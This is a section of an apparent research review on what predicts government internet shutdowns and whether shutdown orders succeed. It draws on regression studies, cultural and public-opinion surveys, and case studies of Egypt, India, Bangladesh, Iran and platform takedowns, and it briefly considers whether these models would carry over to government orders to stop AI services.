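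Other researchers have measured the opportunity for control rather than shutdowns themselves. *Quantifying Nations Exposure to Traffic Observation and Selective Tampering* (2021) puts the state's share of internet provision between 0.90 and 0.97 in Ethiopia, Cuba, Libya and Yemen, and between 0.01 and 0.12 in Colombia, Turkey, Mongolia and Ecuador. The paper warns that these figures show what a government could do, not what it wants to do. Turkey, for example, was among the three countries with the most incidents in the data Howard and colleagues collected, even though the state owns very little of the network.

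Governments can also create a bottleneck by controlling how networks connect. Iran, for example, requires all networks to connect through the national telecoms company. *The Politics of Routing* (2016) compares such connection patterns with Freedom House's internet freedom ratings to identify countries that are well placed to filter traffic or cut it off. Like the ownership study, it is more about a government's capacity to do so than its willingness.

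### Past shutdowns

The Internet Society's NetLoss project has the most conventional regression of the group. Tagat, Phokeer and Kreitem (2024), in *Net Loss*, set out to estimate the economic cost of shutdowns, and as a first step they predicted where shutdowns would happen. Their data cover 92 countries from 2019 to 2022. They used a linear model, in which a coefficient of 0.04 means that the chance of a shutdown rises by 4 percentage points, and added fixed effects for country, month and year. A second model predicts how long shutdowns last. The main estimates are as follows, with standard errors in brackets:

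| Predictor | Chance of a shutdown | Duration model |
|---|---|---|
| Previous shutdown | 0.457 (0.0066) | 96.67 (32.08) |
| Expert rating of the government's ability to cut access | 0.040 (0.025) | 67.09 (29.06) |
| Protests | 0.004 (0.003) | −2.789 (28.78) |
| Riots | 0.0171 (0.0101) | 13.39 (30.80) |
| Election month | 0.0053 (0.0188) | −628.3 (177.5) |
| Deaths in conflict events | 0.001 (0.0009) | 1.576 (0.648) |

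A previous shutdown is by far the best predictor of another one. It is unclear how much higher the probability is after a previous shutdown, because the increase is 45.7 percentage points in the results table but 21.1 in the text. The figures for riots also differ, with an increase of 1.7 points in the table and "roughly" 3.4% in the text.

Past shutdowns may predict future ones because the first makes the next easier, since officials now have a legal template and operators know whom to call. Or the same conditions may cause both. Fixed effects control for conditions that never change, but not for a war or a protest movement that lasts several months. Tagat and colleagues found that the link between past and future shutdowns came from countries where internet traffic depends heavily on a few networks. This fits the first explanation, since a routine is easier to establish with three companies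 than with fifty, but it doesn't rule out the second.

The model for the chance of a shutdown has 312,675 observations, but 92 countries over 48 months make only 4,416 country-months. The shares of battles, protests, riots and other event types in the data add up to one, which implies that each row is a single conflict event. A country with thousands of recorded protests therefore has far more weight in the results than one with few. Tagat and colleagues clustered the standard errors by country, which helps account for repeated observations from the same country but doesn't change this weighting. India had 418 national and regional shutdowns over these years, and the results may describe India better than a typical country.

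### Elections, protests and conflict

Bischof and colleagues found that shutdowns were 16 times as likely on election days, while Tagat and colleagues found no clear effect of election months. Both results could be correct, because monthly data can easily obscure a polling-day cut that is clear in daily data. Tagat and colleagues also included only elections to lower houses of parliament, so they would miss a purely presidential vote, and they counted local shutdowns and service blocks, many of which have nothing to do with elections.

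The daily risk remains small even during elections. Bischof and colleagues put the chance of a national shutdown at 1.6% on an election day, compared with 0.1% on other days. Freyburg and Garbe's figure of 10 shutdowns in 33 elections is much higher because they looked at whole election periods, included platform blocks and studied a region where shutdowns at elections were common. Their figure is a better starting point for forecasting a shutdown at an African election, while Bischof and colleagues' figure is better for estimating the risk of a national blackout on an average polling day.

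The figure for coups is much less certain. Bischof and colleagues estimate a 28.6% chance of a shutdown on the day of a coup, based on two shutdowns in seven coups. The data are compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 71%. The ratio of nearly 300 also depends on a daily baseline that the paper rounds to 0.1%. The ratio would be about 570 if the unrounded baseline were 0.05%, and about 190 if it were 0.15%.

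For protests, the same researchers found a 0.9% daily chance of a shutdown, again compared with 0.1%, but they had protest data only for 2018 and 2019. The pattern for elections, coups and protests held when they used weeks instead of days. It also held when they added fixed effects for country and day, so stable differences between countries can't explain it. It is the best-supported finding in the field. Tagat and colleagues found no clear effect of protests, and their result for riots isn't statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

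A shutdown on the day of a protest may be a response to the protest, or it may have helped to bring people out. Howard and colleagues describe how Egyptians who lost their connections in 2011 went into the streets to find out what was happening. Data that record only the day can't always show which came first.

Violence appears to matter, but the findings differ on how. In Freyburg and Garbe's data, 6 of the 9 violent elections had a shutdown, compared with 4 of the other 24. In the NetLoss model, more deaths are associated with longer shutdowns but have no clear effect on whether one happens. Drawing on a worldwide comparison of internet outages and state repression and a detailed study of Syria, Gohdes finds that shutdowns accompany larger and more indiscriminate violence. Governments that want to target particular opponents have a reason to leave the internet on and watch who uses it.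 If they act on this, a threatened government with good surveillance may order fewer shutdowns than one without it, a difference that a simple regression on political threat would miss.

National averages can also hide political differences within a country. In *Strategic disruptions*, Miner (2025) asks whether Indian shutdowns follow security threats, as officials often claim, or target political opponents. The results fit political targeting. All the places compared share a constitution and supreme court, so national institutions cannot explain the differences between them.

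*Flipping the Kill-Switch* (Sutterlin 2020), a bachelor's thesis at the College of William and Mary, examines why governments shut down the internet. *Disconnectors and the Disconnected* (Fiedler 2024), a master's thesis from Munich, examines national shutdowns and protests in sub-Saharan Africa. Tagat and colleagues cite Sutterlin's thesis as a Praeger book, which makes it look more authoritative than an undergraduate thesis.

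### Income

Shutdowns are more common in poorer countries. In the NetLoss data, average income per head, adjusted for local prices, is about $7,500 in observations with a shutdown and $23,300 in the rest. Bischof and colleagues also found that shutdown years had the lowest incomes and the least broadband access, followed by years with accidental outages.

The effect of income is hard to separate from that of regime type because poor countries are on average less democratic. Shutdowns may also affect income. NetLoss tries to address this with instrumental variables, a method that requires a factor that changes the chance of a shutdown and affects the economy only through shutdowns. Tagat and colleagues chose elections and the government's technical ability to cut access.

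Neither is a convincing choice. In the model for the chance of a shutdown, the estimates for both are statistically indistinguishable from zero. A state that can switch off a national network probably also differs from other states in how it runs its economy. A different method, which follows countries as they move in and out of shutdowns, gave an estimated effect on income per head of −0.011 with a standard error of 0.0192, so the effect could easily be zero. The researchers describe their results as correlations, and the studies don't show whether a country that became richer would order fewer shutdowns.

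### Courts and state capacity

None of these studies tests judicial independence separately. It is included only as one component of V-Dem's liberal democracy index, so even though low scores predict shutdowns, we can't tell which component matters. A country with free elections and weak courts could score about the same as one with strong courts and less free elections.

It also isn't clear whether independent courts make shutdowns more or less likely. An independent judge can stop an unlawful order, which should reduce the number of shutdowns. But an operator may obey more readily when it trusts that the order is lawful and that it can recover its losses later. Independent courts could plausibly lead to fewer attempts but greater compliance with those that remain. The existing studies can't test this because they don't measure compliance separately.

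The nearest measure of state capacity is V-Dem's rating of a government's technical ability to cut internet access. In the NetLoss data, the average rating is 1.94 in observations with a shutdown and 0.34 in the others, on a scale from about −5 to 6. Despite this large difference, the rating's estimated effect in the regression is uncertain. This is partly to be expected with fixed effects, since a country's technical means probably don't change much from one year to the next.

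By contrast, general state capacity is lower on average in the same observations with shutdowns. Their average score on the Fragile States Index, where higher means weaker, is 63.6, compared with 54.7 for observations without shutdowns. These are raw averages from data that give extra weight to countries with many conflict events, but they suggest that a state can be good at cutting off its networks and poor at most other things. Government effectiveness would then be a poor proxy for the ability to order a network shutdown, though it might better predict whether a regulator can track down a company and keep it closed.

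The duration model offers the only statistical hint about capacity in this group of studies. Governments with higher technical ratings had longer shutdowns, though the ratings didn't clearly predict whether a shutdown happened. This would be expected if technical means affect how long governments sustain shutdowns more than their willingness to start them.

This evidence is weak for two reasons. First, NetLoss uses a Tobit model, which represents the tendency towards longer shutdowns as a hidden variable and treats any value below zero as no shutdown. Its coefficients are not extra days, which is why an election month can have a coefficient of −628. The model also includes hundreds of thousands of observations without a shutdown, so each coefficient mixes the chance of a shutdown with its length. Second, the experts who rate technical ability may give a government a higher score because they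 have just seen it keep the internet off for a month.

### Machine learning

*Modeling Digital Repression* (Forner 2026), a paper from the Hawaii International Conference on System Sciences, reverses the usual question by using the features of a shutdown to infer what kind of government ordered it. It combines regime ratings from the Polity 5 project with data on 566 events from 1995 to 2011, the same number and period as in the preprint by Howard and colleagues. One model, a decision tree, uses a series of yes-or-no questions to estimate how severe each event was. The other, a logistic regression refitted on many random resamples of the data, classifies the regime.

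The paper reports an accuracy of over 93%. Guessing "authoritarian" every time would be correct for about 51% of the incidents in the preprint, so the reported accuracy is a large improvement if it holds up on new data. But the dataset includes no cases in which a country decided against a shutdown, so the model cannot estimate how likely a shutdown is. Forner says the models are not for real-time prediction. The data also end in 2011, before most of the shutdowns on the modern lists.

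Tagat and colleagues propose a more useful kind of machine learning for future work. They would train a model such as a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and test its forecasts on shutdowns left out of the training data. A country-level model that did well on this test could be used to forecast shutdowns, whereas the coefficients in the existing studies mostly describe the data used to estimate them.

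### Attempts, capacity and cause

The outcome in nearly all these models is a recorded shutdown, which requires both an attempt and at least brief compliance. Suppose one government orders a shutdown on 20% of occasions and operators obey half the time, while another orders one on 10% of occasions and operators always obey. Both have a recorded shutdown on 10% of occasions, so a regression would treat them as identical, although operators under the second government are twice as likely to obey an order.

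This problem affects state ownership more than any other predictor. Freyburg and Garbe argue that a state-owned provider should find it harder to refuse a shutdown order, but their data record only whether a shutdown took place. Governments with loyal operators may get more of their orders carried out, or they may give more orders because they expect no trouble. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need data on elections at which a government asked for a shutdown and the providers refused.

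Regime type and protests more plausibly affect the decision to attempt a shutdown. A protest gives a government a reason to cut the internet but doesn't make the network easier to cut, so the results for protests, elections and coups are good evidence about willingness but poor evidence about capacity. Most of the effect of autocracy probably also reflects willingness, although fear of the government may make operators more obedient.

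An institution that reliably predicts shutdowns may not cause them, so reforming it may not prevent them. A government may keep the main internet provider in state hands because it wants control of the internet. Selling the provider would then change little, because the government would still want control and, as Freyburg and Garbe note, could write shutdown duties into the licences of private companies.

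### Whether anyone has extended these models to AI

No published study appears to fit a statistical model to shutdowns of online services and then apply it to AI. The closest work on AI is legal. *The Law of Stop* (2026) surveys the rules under which people or authorities can interrupt AI systems, including powers in China's and South Korea's recent laws. Such a survey can show which governments have the legal power to order a stop, but not whether they use it.

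Adding AI services to an existing model would not work well. The models are based almost entirely on orders to internet providers, which depend on a state licence and have equipment in the country. An order to close an AI service at source goes to a developer or cloud host, which may have neither a licence nor equipment there. State ownership of the address space would have no obvious bearing on whether such a company complied. The predictors of a government's willingness to order a shutdown might carry over somewhat better, but they come from cases where governments were trying to control protests, elections and exams, and a government may have quite different reasons for stopping an AI model.

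A proper study of AI shutdowns would need a row for each AI service in each country, and would need to cover failed shutdown orders as well as successful ones. Governments have issued too few of these orders for a regression to be very informative, even with a rare-event correction. Researchers could start recording refusals and partial compliance now, while there are few enough cases to check each one by hand.

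## National culture and public support: value indices and surveys

National culture may help explain why countries with similar institutions differ in how readily they shut services down. Researchers have measured values and attitudes in many countries, but hardly any have compared them with shutdowns. The closest evidence, from research on press freedom, suggests that culture adds little to predictions based on a country's institutions, although an effect of culture would have been hard to detect in that test.

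### Four hypotheses

In a country with high power distance, where people accept an unequal spread of power, an engineer ordered to close a service may do so without asking about the order's legal basis, which would raise compliance. Persistence might also rise, because users who accept the government's right to close the service have less reason to look for a way around the block.

Collectivism would matter earlier, when the government decides whether to act. If people value public order above their own access to a service, officials risk less anger by cutting it off, so they would probably attempt more shutdowns. High uncertainty avoidance could also lead to more attempts, since people uncomfortable with ambiguity may prefer to stop a service, especially a new AI model, rather than wait to find out how dangerous it is. But the same people may dislike a government that can switch off their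 messaging app without warning, so the overall effect of uncertainty avoidance is unclear.

Trust in government could make formal orders unnecessary, because an operator that believes officials have a good reason may withdraw a service when they ask. It is hard to tell whether an operator complied out of trust or fear, because a company that expects a fine or a police raid also complies quickly.

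Hofstede's scores may not separate deference to authority from collectivism. *Privacy protection laws, national culture, and artificial intelligence innovation around the world* (Yoon, Belkhouja and Dau, 2025) cites research suggesting that power distance and individualism are opposite ends of a single dimension. If so, countries where people defer to authority are mostly those where people put the group first, and either trait could explain a correlation between the scores and shutdowns.

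### Direct tests

No published study appears to test whether Hofstede's scores, or measures from the World Values Survey (an international series of surveys on beliefs), predict internet shutdowns or censorship. The closest work is a master's thesis on press freedom at Central European University. *Media Freedom and Democracy* (Kovalenko, 2009) found that power distance, uncertainty avoidance and individualism were all related to press freedom in 74 countries. All three were also related to democracy, so the thesis can't easily show that culture has a separate effect on press freedom.

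Tran, Mahmood and colleagues (2011), in *Linking Measures of Global Press Freedom to Development and Culture*, tried to isolate that effect in 65 countries. They added predictors to a regression in blocks and recorded how much more of the variation in press freedom each block explained. They did this twice, once with ratings from Freedom House and once with ratings from Reporters Without Borders:

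| Predictors, in the order added | Freedom House | Reporters Without Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Six World Bank governance indicators | 92.7% | 83.4% |
| Six measures of trade and investment | 0.5% (not significant) | 4.1% |
| Power distance | 0.7% | 0.1% (not significant) |

The coefficient on power distance in the Freedom House model is 0.123. A country one standard deviation (22 points) higher on power distance would therefore score about 2.7 points worse on a 100-point scale, which is a small difference.

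The null result for the Reporters Without Borders ratings is probably more relevant to shutdowns. Tran and colleagues explain that Freedom House rates the conditions that could lead to violations of press freedom, while Reporters Without Borders rates actual violations. A shutdown is an event, so it is closer to an actual violation.

But the test made an effect of culture hard to detect. One of the six governance indicators, voice and accountability, covers media freedom, so the first block partly uses press freedom to predict press freedom. Power distance could explain only the variation that the first block left unexplained. A study that tried to predict shutdowns from culture would have the same problem if it controlled for a democracy index that already counts censorship.

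### Public support for shutdowns

Culture might also work through public opinion, on which there is more data. Pollsters have mostly asked about censorship or regulation in general, and the results depend heavily on the wording. *Internet Use, Freedom Supply, and Demand for Internet Freedom* (Shen, 2017) analyses an Internet Society survey of 10,789 internet users and summarises earlier polls by the University of Maryland and the BBC. More recent figures come from Afrobarometer, a research network that surveys public opinion across Africa, and from the Pew Research Center (Poushter, Smerkovich and colleagues, 2025, *Free Expression Seen as Important Globally*).

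| Survey | Countries | What respondents were judging | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Maryland, 2008 | 20 | Whether the government has the right to keep people from some online content | 30% said yes |
| BBC, 2009–10 | 26 | Whether the internet should never be regulated | 53% agreed |
| Internet Society, 2012 (internet users only) | 20 | Whether some form of online censorship should exist | 73.5% agreed |
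| Afrobarometer, published 2022 | 34 | Government restrictions on access to digital media | 35% in favour |
| Pew, 2024–25 | 35 | Importance of using the internet without government censorship | Median of 55% said "very important" |

None of these polls included a question on whether a government should cut off the internet during a riot, block a particular app or order a company to close.

Many people support both online freedom and government control of the internet. In the survey Shen analysed, 88.7% wanted freedom of expression online, but nearly three-quarters accepted some censorship and 69% thought each country had the right to govern the internet as it saw fit. A government could probably find majority support either for or against a shutdown, depending on which principle it mentioned.

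The scores can also be misleading. The United States was the only country whose average for "demand for internet freedom" fell below 3 out of 4. Two of the four statements behind that score were about whether internet access is a human right and whether the government must ensure it. Americans may have scored low because they were sceptical of government obligations rather than tolerant of censorship.

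African surveys come closest to the question of shutdowns. The Conversation's *Africans are concerned about ills of social media but oppose government restrictions* reports on nine countries that Afrobarometer surveyed in 2019. Asked to choose, 51% of respondents preferred unrestricted access and 34% preferred government regulation of access on the grounds that online information was dividing the country. Support for unrestricted access ranged from 40% in Malawi to 63% in Côte d'Ivoire, and was 67% among daily internet users.

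The article concludes that shutdowns are probably not popular, and Good Authority's *Africans are embracing digital media but they're wary of the downsides* concludes the same from a similar split of 48% to 36%. That seems reasonable for a long blackout, since even people who favour regulation may not want to lose all access, but it is less certain for a block on one app for a few days around an election. *Promise and peril* (Conroy-Krutz and Koné, 2022) presents the 34-country results as a mixture of concern about social media and opposition to restricting it, and a government could appeal to that concern.

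Public support for other freedoms doesn't reliably indicate support for internet access. In Malawi, 83% of people want to be able to join any organisation they choose, according to Afrobarometer's *Demand for civic space holds strong across Africa as supply wanes* (2026). That is more than twice the share who favoured unrestricted internet access in 2019.

Public opinion also matches government behaviour poorly. In Pew's surveys, 42% of people in both India and Japan called uncensored internet use very important, yet India has one of the highest shutdown counts in the world and Japan does not. In Turkey the share was 65%, higher than in Britain or France, although Turkey has a long record of interfering with the internet. An older Pew poll, from 2014, gives the hypothesis some support. Majorities opposed internet censorship in 22 of 24 developing countries, and the two exceptions, Pakistan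 and Uganda, have both had prominent shutdowns.

Where public opinion and policy do match, people may have come to accept the censorship they live under, or governments may censor because people accept it. Shen found that support for internet control, measured on a 4-point scale, was 0.073 points lower for each extra point on a 0–10 democracy index, so a five-point gap in democracy corresponds to about 0.37 points. The survey also found that people who perceived more censorship wanted both more control and more freedom.

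An American experiment that Shen describes gives better evidence about trust. Researchers asked people whether they wanted to see images of soldiers' coffins and told some that the Bush administration had banned coverage of such images. Hearing about the ban made Bush's supporters less interested in seeing them but had no significant effect on his opponents. Trust in a particular government may therefore matter more than general cultural respect for authority, though people lose much less when they can't see a photograph than when they can't use a service.

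### Attitudes to AI

*Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025) is the broadest comparison of national attitudes to AI that also considers culture. It uses an online survey of 48,340 adults in 47 countries, conducted between November 2024 and January 2025. Respondents rated how much they accepted AI use, how trustworthy they thought AI was and how willing they were to rely on it. People in more democratic countries gave lower ratings on all three.

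An individualism score based on the World Values Survey was available for 42 of the countries. The table shows how many standard deviations each outcome changes when a country is one standard deviation higher on individualism or democracy. The full controls are age, sex, education, national income and AI literacy.

| Outcome | Individualism, controlling for democracy only | Individualism, full controls | Democracy, full controls |
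|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of AI | −0.421 | 0.034 | −0.349 |
| Perceived trustworthiness | −0.540 | −0.209 | −0.258 |
| Trust in AI | −0.512 | −0.143 | −0.247 |

Individualism is linked with acceptance in the first column, but the link disappears with full controls. Some association with trustworthiness remains but is significant only at the 10% level. The last model estimates effects for twelve predictors from 42 countries, so adding a few countries could change the estimates considerably. Kiss and Rosa-García warn that the countries without culture scores are not a random selection.

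Accepting AI also doesn't necessarily mean opposing a shutdown. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may still want the government to be able to close it after an accident. If acceptance does make people resist shutdowns, collectivism would make AI shutdowns less popular, contrary to the collectivism hypothesis, because the more collectivist countries in this sample were initially more favourable to AI.

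Yoon and colleagues compared AI patenting before and after the European Union announced the General Data Protection Regulation, its main privacy law, with countries outside the law's reach as a comparison group. Patenting was lower in the affected countries after the announcement. The effect was stronger in countries with high power distance or uncertainty avoidance and weaker in individualistic ones.

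This fits the idea that people in some cultures take rules more seriously. But the inventors were anticipating the cost of getting personal data, and nobody had ordered them to close anything. A fall in patents doesn't show whether a company would turn off a working service or keep it off.

*Who in The World Supports Free Speech* (Skaaning and Krishnarajan, 2025) found that support for free speech in 33 countries ranged from 54% to 88%, with Hungary and Venezuela near the top alongside Scandinavia. According to NextShark's *Less young Americans support free speech, global survey finds*, most respondents also wanted both governments and technology companies to regulate generative AI, while respondents in India and Pakistan were among the most permissive towards AI-generated speech. Both countries' governments often shut down the internet. The AI findings come from a brief news report, but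 they are a further reason not to infer a government's behaviour from its public's attitudes.

### Confounding and other statistical problems

Culture scores are related to income and democracy, so a raw correlation with shutdowns can be large even if culture has no effect of its own. A partial correlation estimates how closely two variables are related after removing what a third predicts about each:

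r(x,y given z) = (r(x,y) − r(x,z) × r(y,z)) / √[(1 − r(x,z)²)(1 − r(y,z)²)]

In an invented sample of 60 countries, let x be power distance, y the frequency of shutdowns and z democracy. Power distance has a correlation of 0.45 with shutdowns and −0.65 with democracy, and democracy has a correlation of −0.60 with shutdowns. Then:

(0.45 − 0.39) / √(0.5775 × 0.64) = 0.06 / 0.608 ≈ 0.10

Power distance accounts for about 20% of the variation in shutdowns before the adjustment (0.45²) and about 1% of the remaining variation after it. With 60 countries, the 95% confidence interval for the adjusted correlation runs from about −0.16 to 0.35, so the result is consistent with both no effect and a moderate one.

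Culture could still affect shutdowns despite the result of this calculation. If deference to authority helped to keep these countries undemocratic, some of its effect on shutdowns would work through democracy, and controlling for democracy would remove that part. The numbers would be the same if democracy had shaped the culture instead. A regression also tends to give more weight to the more accurately measured of two related predictors. Researchers update democracy ratings every year, while Hofstede's original scores are more than fifty years old.

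Small samples make these problems worse. Hofstede's original scores covered 40 countries, and later surveys extended them to 93. With the 42 countries in Kiss and Rosa-García's culture analysis, even a simple correlation must exceed about 0.30 to be significant at the 5% level.

Neighbouring countries aren't independent cases, since they often share a religion, a colonial history or a legal tradition. In Tran and colleagues' data, the 11 Asian countries have an average power distance of 75, compared with 54 for the 29 European ones, and much less press freedom. The difference in press freedom could reflect culture or almost anything else that differs between the two continents. The seven African countries have slightly lower power distance than the 16 in the Americas but less press freedom, the reverse of the expected pattern.

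If 65 countries were split evenly among five regions, culture varied only between regions, and outcomes within a region had a correlation of 0.3, the 65 countries would provide about as much information as 14 independent ones (65 / (1 + 12 × 0.3) ≈ 14).

A more basic problem is that national averages describe populations, while a minister or regulator makes the decision. Shen found that differences between countries accounted for only 16% of the variation in support for internet control, and the rest was among people in the same country. Even a perfect measure of national culture would leave most individual differences unexplained, and people who reach high office are not a random sample of the population. Culture also changes too slowly to explain the timing of shutdowns. Myanmar's nightly internet cuts began after the 2021 coup, and the population's values had presumably changed little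 in the months before it.

A better test would compare how often a multinational telecoms operator's local managers refuse, delay or question similar government orders in different countries. This would hold the company's ownership and policies roughly constant, much as Hofstede did by surveying only IBM's staff. But the company would have to disclose its refusals, which could anger the governments that license it.

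## How orders succeed or fail: case studies of networks and online platforms

The statistical studies don't record what happened between an order and its result. Case studies can trace who received an order, what they did, and why the service stayed down or came back. In the best-known cases, operators nearly always obeyed. The shutdowns differed much more in how long they lasted, what they cost and whether users found a substitute.

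### Process tracing

Political scientists call this method process tracing. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, defines it as the systematic examination of evidence chosen to answer specific questions and test hypotheses about a case. He distinguishes four kinds of test. Failing a "hoop" test eliminates a hypothesis and passing a "smoking-gun" test confirms one, but the opposite results are inconclusive. A "doubly decisive" test can either confirm or eliminate a hypothesis, and a "straw-in-the-wind" test can do neither.

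Bangladesh lost internet access during deadly protests in July 2024, and the government blamed a fire at a data centre. The timing made a deliberate shutdown more likely but didn't prove one. After the government fell, an official inquiry found that the fire had nothing to do with the outage, which ruled out the government's explanation. The inquiry also found that the technology minister, Zunaid Ahmed Palak, had verbally told the head of the telecoms regulator to have operators turn off the internet. That finding is close to conclusive evidence of a deliberate shutdown, although the inquiry took place under a new government with reason to blame the old one.

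Case studies can't show how often orders succeed, because researchers and journalists choose conspicuous cases. Three of the governments below fell within weeks of a shutdown, while most shutdowns last a day or less and attract little attention abroad. Orders that operators quietly refused are also missing.

### Egypt, 2011

Mass protests against Egypt's President Hosni Mubarak began on 25 January 2011. Shortly after midnight on 28 January, the country's four main internet providers disconnected on government orders, mostly by withdrawing their routes. *Analysis of Country-wide Internet Outages Caused by Censorship* (Dainotti, Squarcella and colleagues, 2013) describes this method as more flexible than switching off equipment spread over a wide area. According to a summary of that research by Lantern, which makes software for getting around censorship, about 2,500 of Egypt's 2,928 visible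 address blocks disappeared within 20 minutes. Lantern also says that all the undersea cable links ended at one exchange controlled by the state telecoms company.

One smaller provider, Noor, stayed connected at first, perhaps because the government wanted to spare the stock exchange, which was one of its customers. Three days later, Noor's routes were gone too and the exchange's website was unreachable, according to *Connectivity status for Egypt* (Eubanks, 2011), a post to a mailing list for network engineers.

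The L.A. Times' *Egypt orders mobile phone carriers to suspend service* (2011) reported Vodafone's statement that Egyptian law gave the authorities the right to order a suspension of mobile service and obliged the company to comply. A Vodafone spokesman later said, as quoted by Antara News, that the authorities could have closed the network themselves and that service would then have taken much longer to restore. If that is true, a refusal would have made the blackout longer, and Vodafone's compliance gave the government a shutdown that was easy to reverse. However, Vodafone had an obvious reason to say that it had no choice, since it was accused of helping a dictator.

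The authorities also used emergency powers to make mobile networks send text messages. Zawya (2011) reported that Vodafone objected to this as unacceptable, but the messages had been going out since the protests began.

Egypt restored the internet on 2 February, after five days. Dainotti and colleagues note that the shutdown did not stop the protests and may have brought more people into the streets. The government was able to make operators comply and keep the country offline, but Mubarak still resigned on 11 February.

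### India's routine orders

India has turned shutdowns into an administrative procedure. Its 2017 suspension rules let the national or a state home secretary suspend telecoms services in a public emergency or for public safety. In urgent cases another senior official can issue the order, but it lapses unless the home secretary confirms it within 24 hours. A police officer takes the order to the telecoms companies, whose licences require them to comply. A committee of senior civil servants reviews the order within five working days, but no judge examines it unless somebody sues.

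In January 2020, in a case about the Kashmir shutdown, India's Supreme Court ruled that the government could not suspend the internet indefinitely and had to publish its orders. The government later limited each order to 15 days, but officials can issue a new one when it expires. High-speed mobile data in Jammu and Kashmir stayed off for about 18 months from August 2019. The Telecommunications Act of 2023 replaced the colonial-era telegraph law that authorized the 2017 rules and kept the power to suspend services. Rules issued under the act in 2024 kept the 15-day limit and the committee of officials.

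*How Governments Turn the Internet into a Weapon* (Schneier and Rosson, 2025) puts India's total at 855 shutdowns, compared with 149 for Myanmar, the second-highest total. India's legal procedure probably helps explain the difference, because it gives officials a form to fill in and operators a document to rely on, while the checks come mostly after the shutdown has begun. Most of India's shutdowns are also local, so an official can cut off a few districts without stopping business in the rest of the country.

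### Bangladesh, 2024

Bangladesh's government used no such procedure. The minister gave the regulator a spoken instruction, the regulator passed it to the operators, and that was enough to take a country of about 170 million people almost completely offline on 18 July. According to the inquiry, the telecoms division never gave administrative approval for the mobile shutdown or for the restoration of service.

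The students who led the protests wanted the government to reserve fewer of its jobs under quotas. On 22 July they suspended their protests for two days and added restoring the internet to their demands. Broadband came back on 24 July and mobile data on 28 July, while Facebook and other platforms stayed blocked until the end of the month. When larger protests began, the government cut the internet again on 4 August. About 90 people died that day. Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina resigned and fled on 5 August, and the internet returned within hours.

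The blackout may have delayed Hasina's fall by making it harder to organise protests, or hastened it by angering people who had stayed at home. It also shows that operators will carry out an order with little or no legal paperwork, at least while they expect the government to survive. In December 2025, a tribunal issued an arrest warrant for her son, Sajeeb Wazed Joy, in a case that included the shutdown. The warrant may make officials elsewhere slower to give such orders.

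### Iran, January to May 2026

Iran's authorities cut off internet and phone services on 8 January 2026, during nationwide protests in which security forces killed thousands of people. The authorities relaxed the blackout on 28 January, but most users could reach only approved sites. When Israel and the United States began bombing the country on 28 February, connections to the outside world fell to 4% of normal and then to about 1%. They stayed there until President Masoud Pezeshkian ordered the internet restored on 25 May.

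The Iranian state had spent years preparing for this. It limits the number of gateways between the country's networks and the rest of the world, as an article from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) explains. Providers must obey shutdown orders, which need no judicial review, or risk losing their licences and facing criminal penalties.

Iran has also built a domestic network that can keep banks, government services and approved apps running while the country is cut off from the global internet. But early reports described this network as down too, and by April users had only a slow, basic service with mostly state-run news and messaging. Businesses lost access to foreign tools such as Slack and Google Meet. Even so, a government that can keep some payments and public services working can sustain a blackout for longer than one that has to shut everything down.

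Starlink, the American satellite internet service, was the main way around the blackout. Its terminals connect directly to satellites, so traffic doesn't pass through Iran's gateways. Smugglers had brought an estimated 50,000 terminals into the country, according to CEPA, and protesters used them to send photos abroad. The authorities responded in several ways:

- They jammed GPS, which terminals use to work out where they are. On average about 30% of the data sent over Starlink was lost, and in some areas 80%.
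- Security forces searched homes for terminals. CEPA reports an announced seizure of 108, a tiny share of the total. The government claimed to have cut off 40,000 Starlink connections.
- Under Iranian law, terminal owners can face up to ten years in prison or even execution.

Jamming works only within range of a transmitter. Interference in the city of Shiraz stopped after an air strike on a nearby mountain, which suggests a single site had caused it. But even if every smuggled terminal had worked, there would have been only one for about every 1,800 people. Satellite access made the blackout much less effective at hiding the killings, but it didn't reconnect the population.

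Government officials also disagreed about when to end the blackout. In April the science minister said that the communications ministry faced "considerations beyond its authority", while officials close to the president opposed plans by allies of the Revolutionary Guards to give different groups different levels of access. The internet came back because the president ordered it, and neither courts nor operators forced him to.

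### What the blackouts cost

Published estimates cover different things and often come from people with an interest in the result:

| Shutdown | Estimated cost | Who made the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt, 2011 | $18 million a day, $90 million in total | OECD, a group of mostly rich countries |
| Bangladesh, July 2024 | $10 billion | Foreign investors' chamber of commerce |
| Iran, January 2026 | $35.7 million a day | Iran's communications minister |
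| Iran, April 2026 | $70–80 million a day, including indirect costs | An Iranian official |

The Egyptian figure counts only the lost output of the blocked telecoms and internet services. The OECD warned that the long-term cost could be greater because foreign companies would doubt the reliability of Egypt's networks, according to AP's *Egypt internet clampdown cost $90 mln, OECD says* (2011). The Bangladeshi figure equals about eight days of the country's economic output. The country was also under curfew, with factories and banks closed, so the internet shutdown alone can't account for most of that loss.

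At the minister's daily cost figure, the 88 days of Iran's second phase would have cost about $3.1 billion. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, estimated that 81 shutdowns worldwide between July 2015 and June 2016 cost more than $2.4 billion in total, according to Global Network Initiative's *New Report Reveals the Economic Costs of Internet Shutdowns*. That averages about $30 million per shutdown.

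High costs don't reliably make a government end a shutdown. Iran continued its shutdown for months at a cost its own minister acknowledged. Schneier and Rosson describe how the Taliban's national blackout in Afghanistan in September 2025 grounded flights and interrupted banking. It ended after two days. Costs may have shortened it, but the Taliban didn't publicly explain the decision.

### Megaupload and The Pirate Bay

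A network shutdown usually ends when the government decides to end it. When authorities target a platform, they often want to close it permanently, but its operator can move.

In January 2012, American prosecutors charged the people behind Megaupload, a file-storage site with a claimed 60 million registered users, with conspiracy to infringe copyright. New Zealand police raided founder Kim Dotcom's mansion and arrested him and members of his staff. The authorities also seized the company's assets, its servers in Virginia and its domain name. Horten (2026) writes in *How could they ban X?* that the operation took about two and a half years to prepare.

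Megaupload never reopened, but a year after the raid its founder, Dotcom, launched a similar storage service, Mega, from New Zealand. As of January 2026, New Zealand had still not extradited him to the United States.

The Pirate Bay, a Swedish site that helped people find pirated films and music, survived similar treatment. Swedish police raided it in 2006, and a Stockholm court found its operators liable in 2009. The site moved its servers and domain names out of the European Union's jurisdiction, and by Horten's figures it grew from 20 million users in 2008 to 50 million in 2014.

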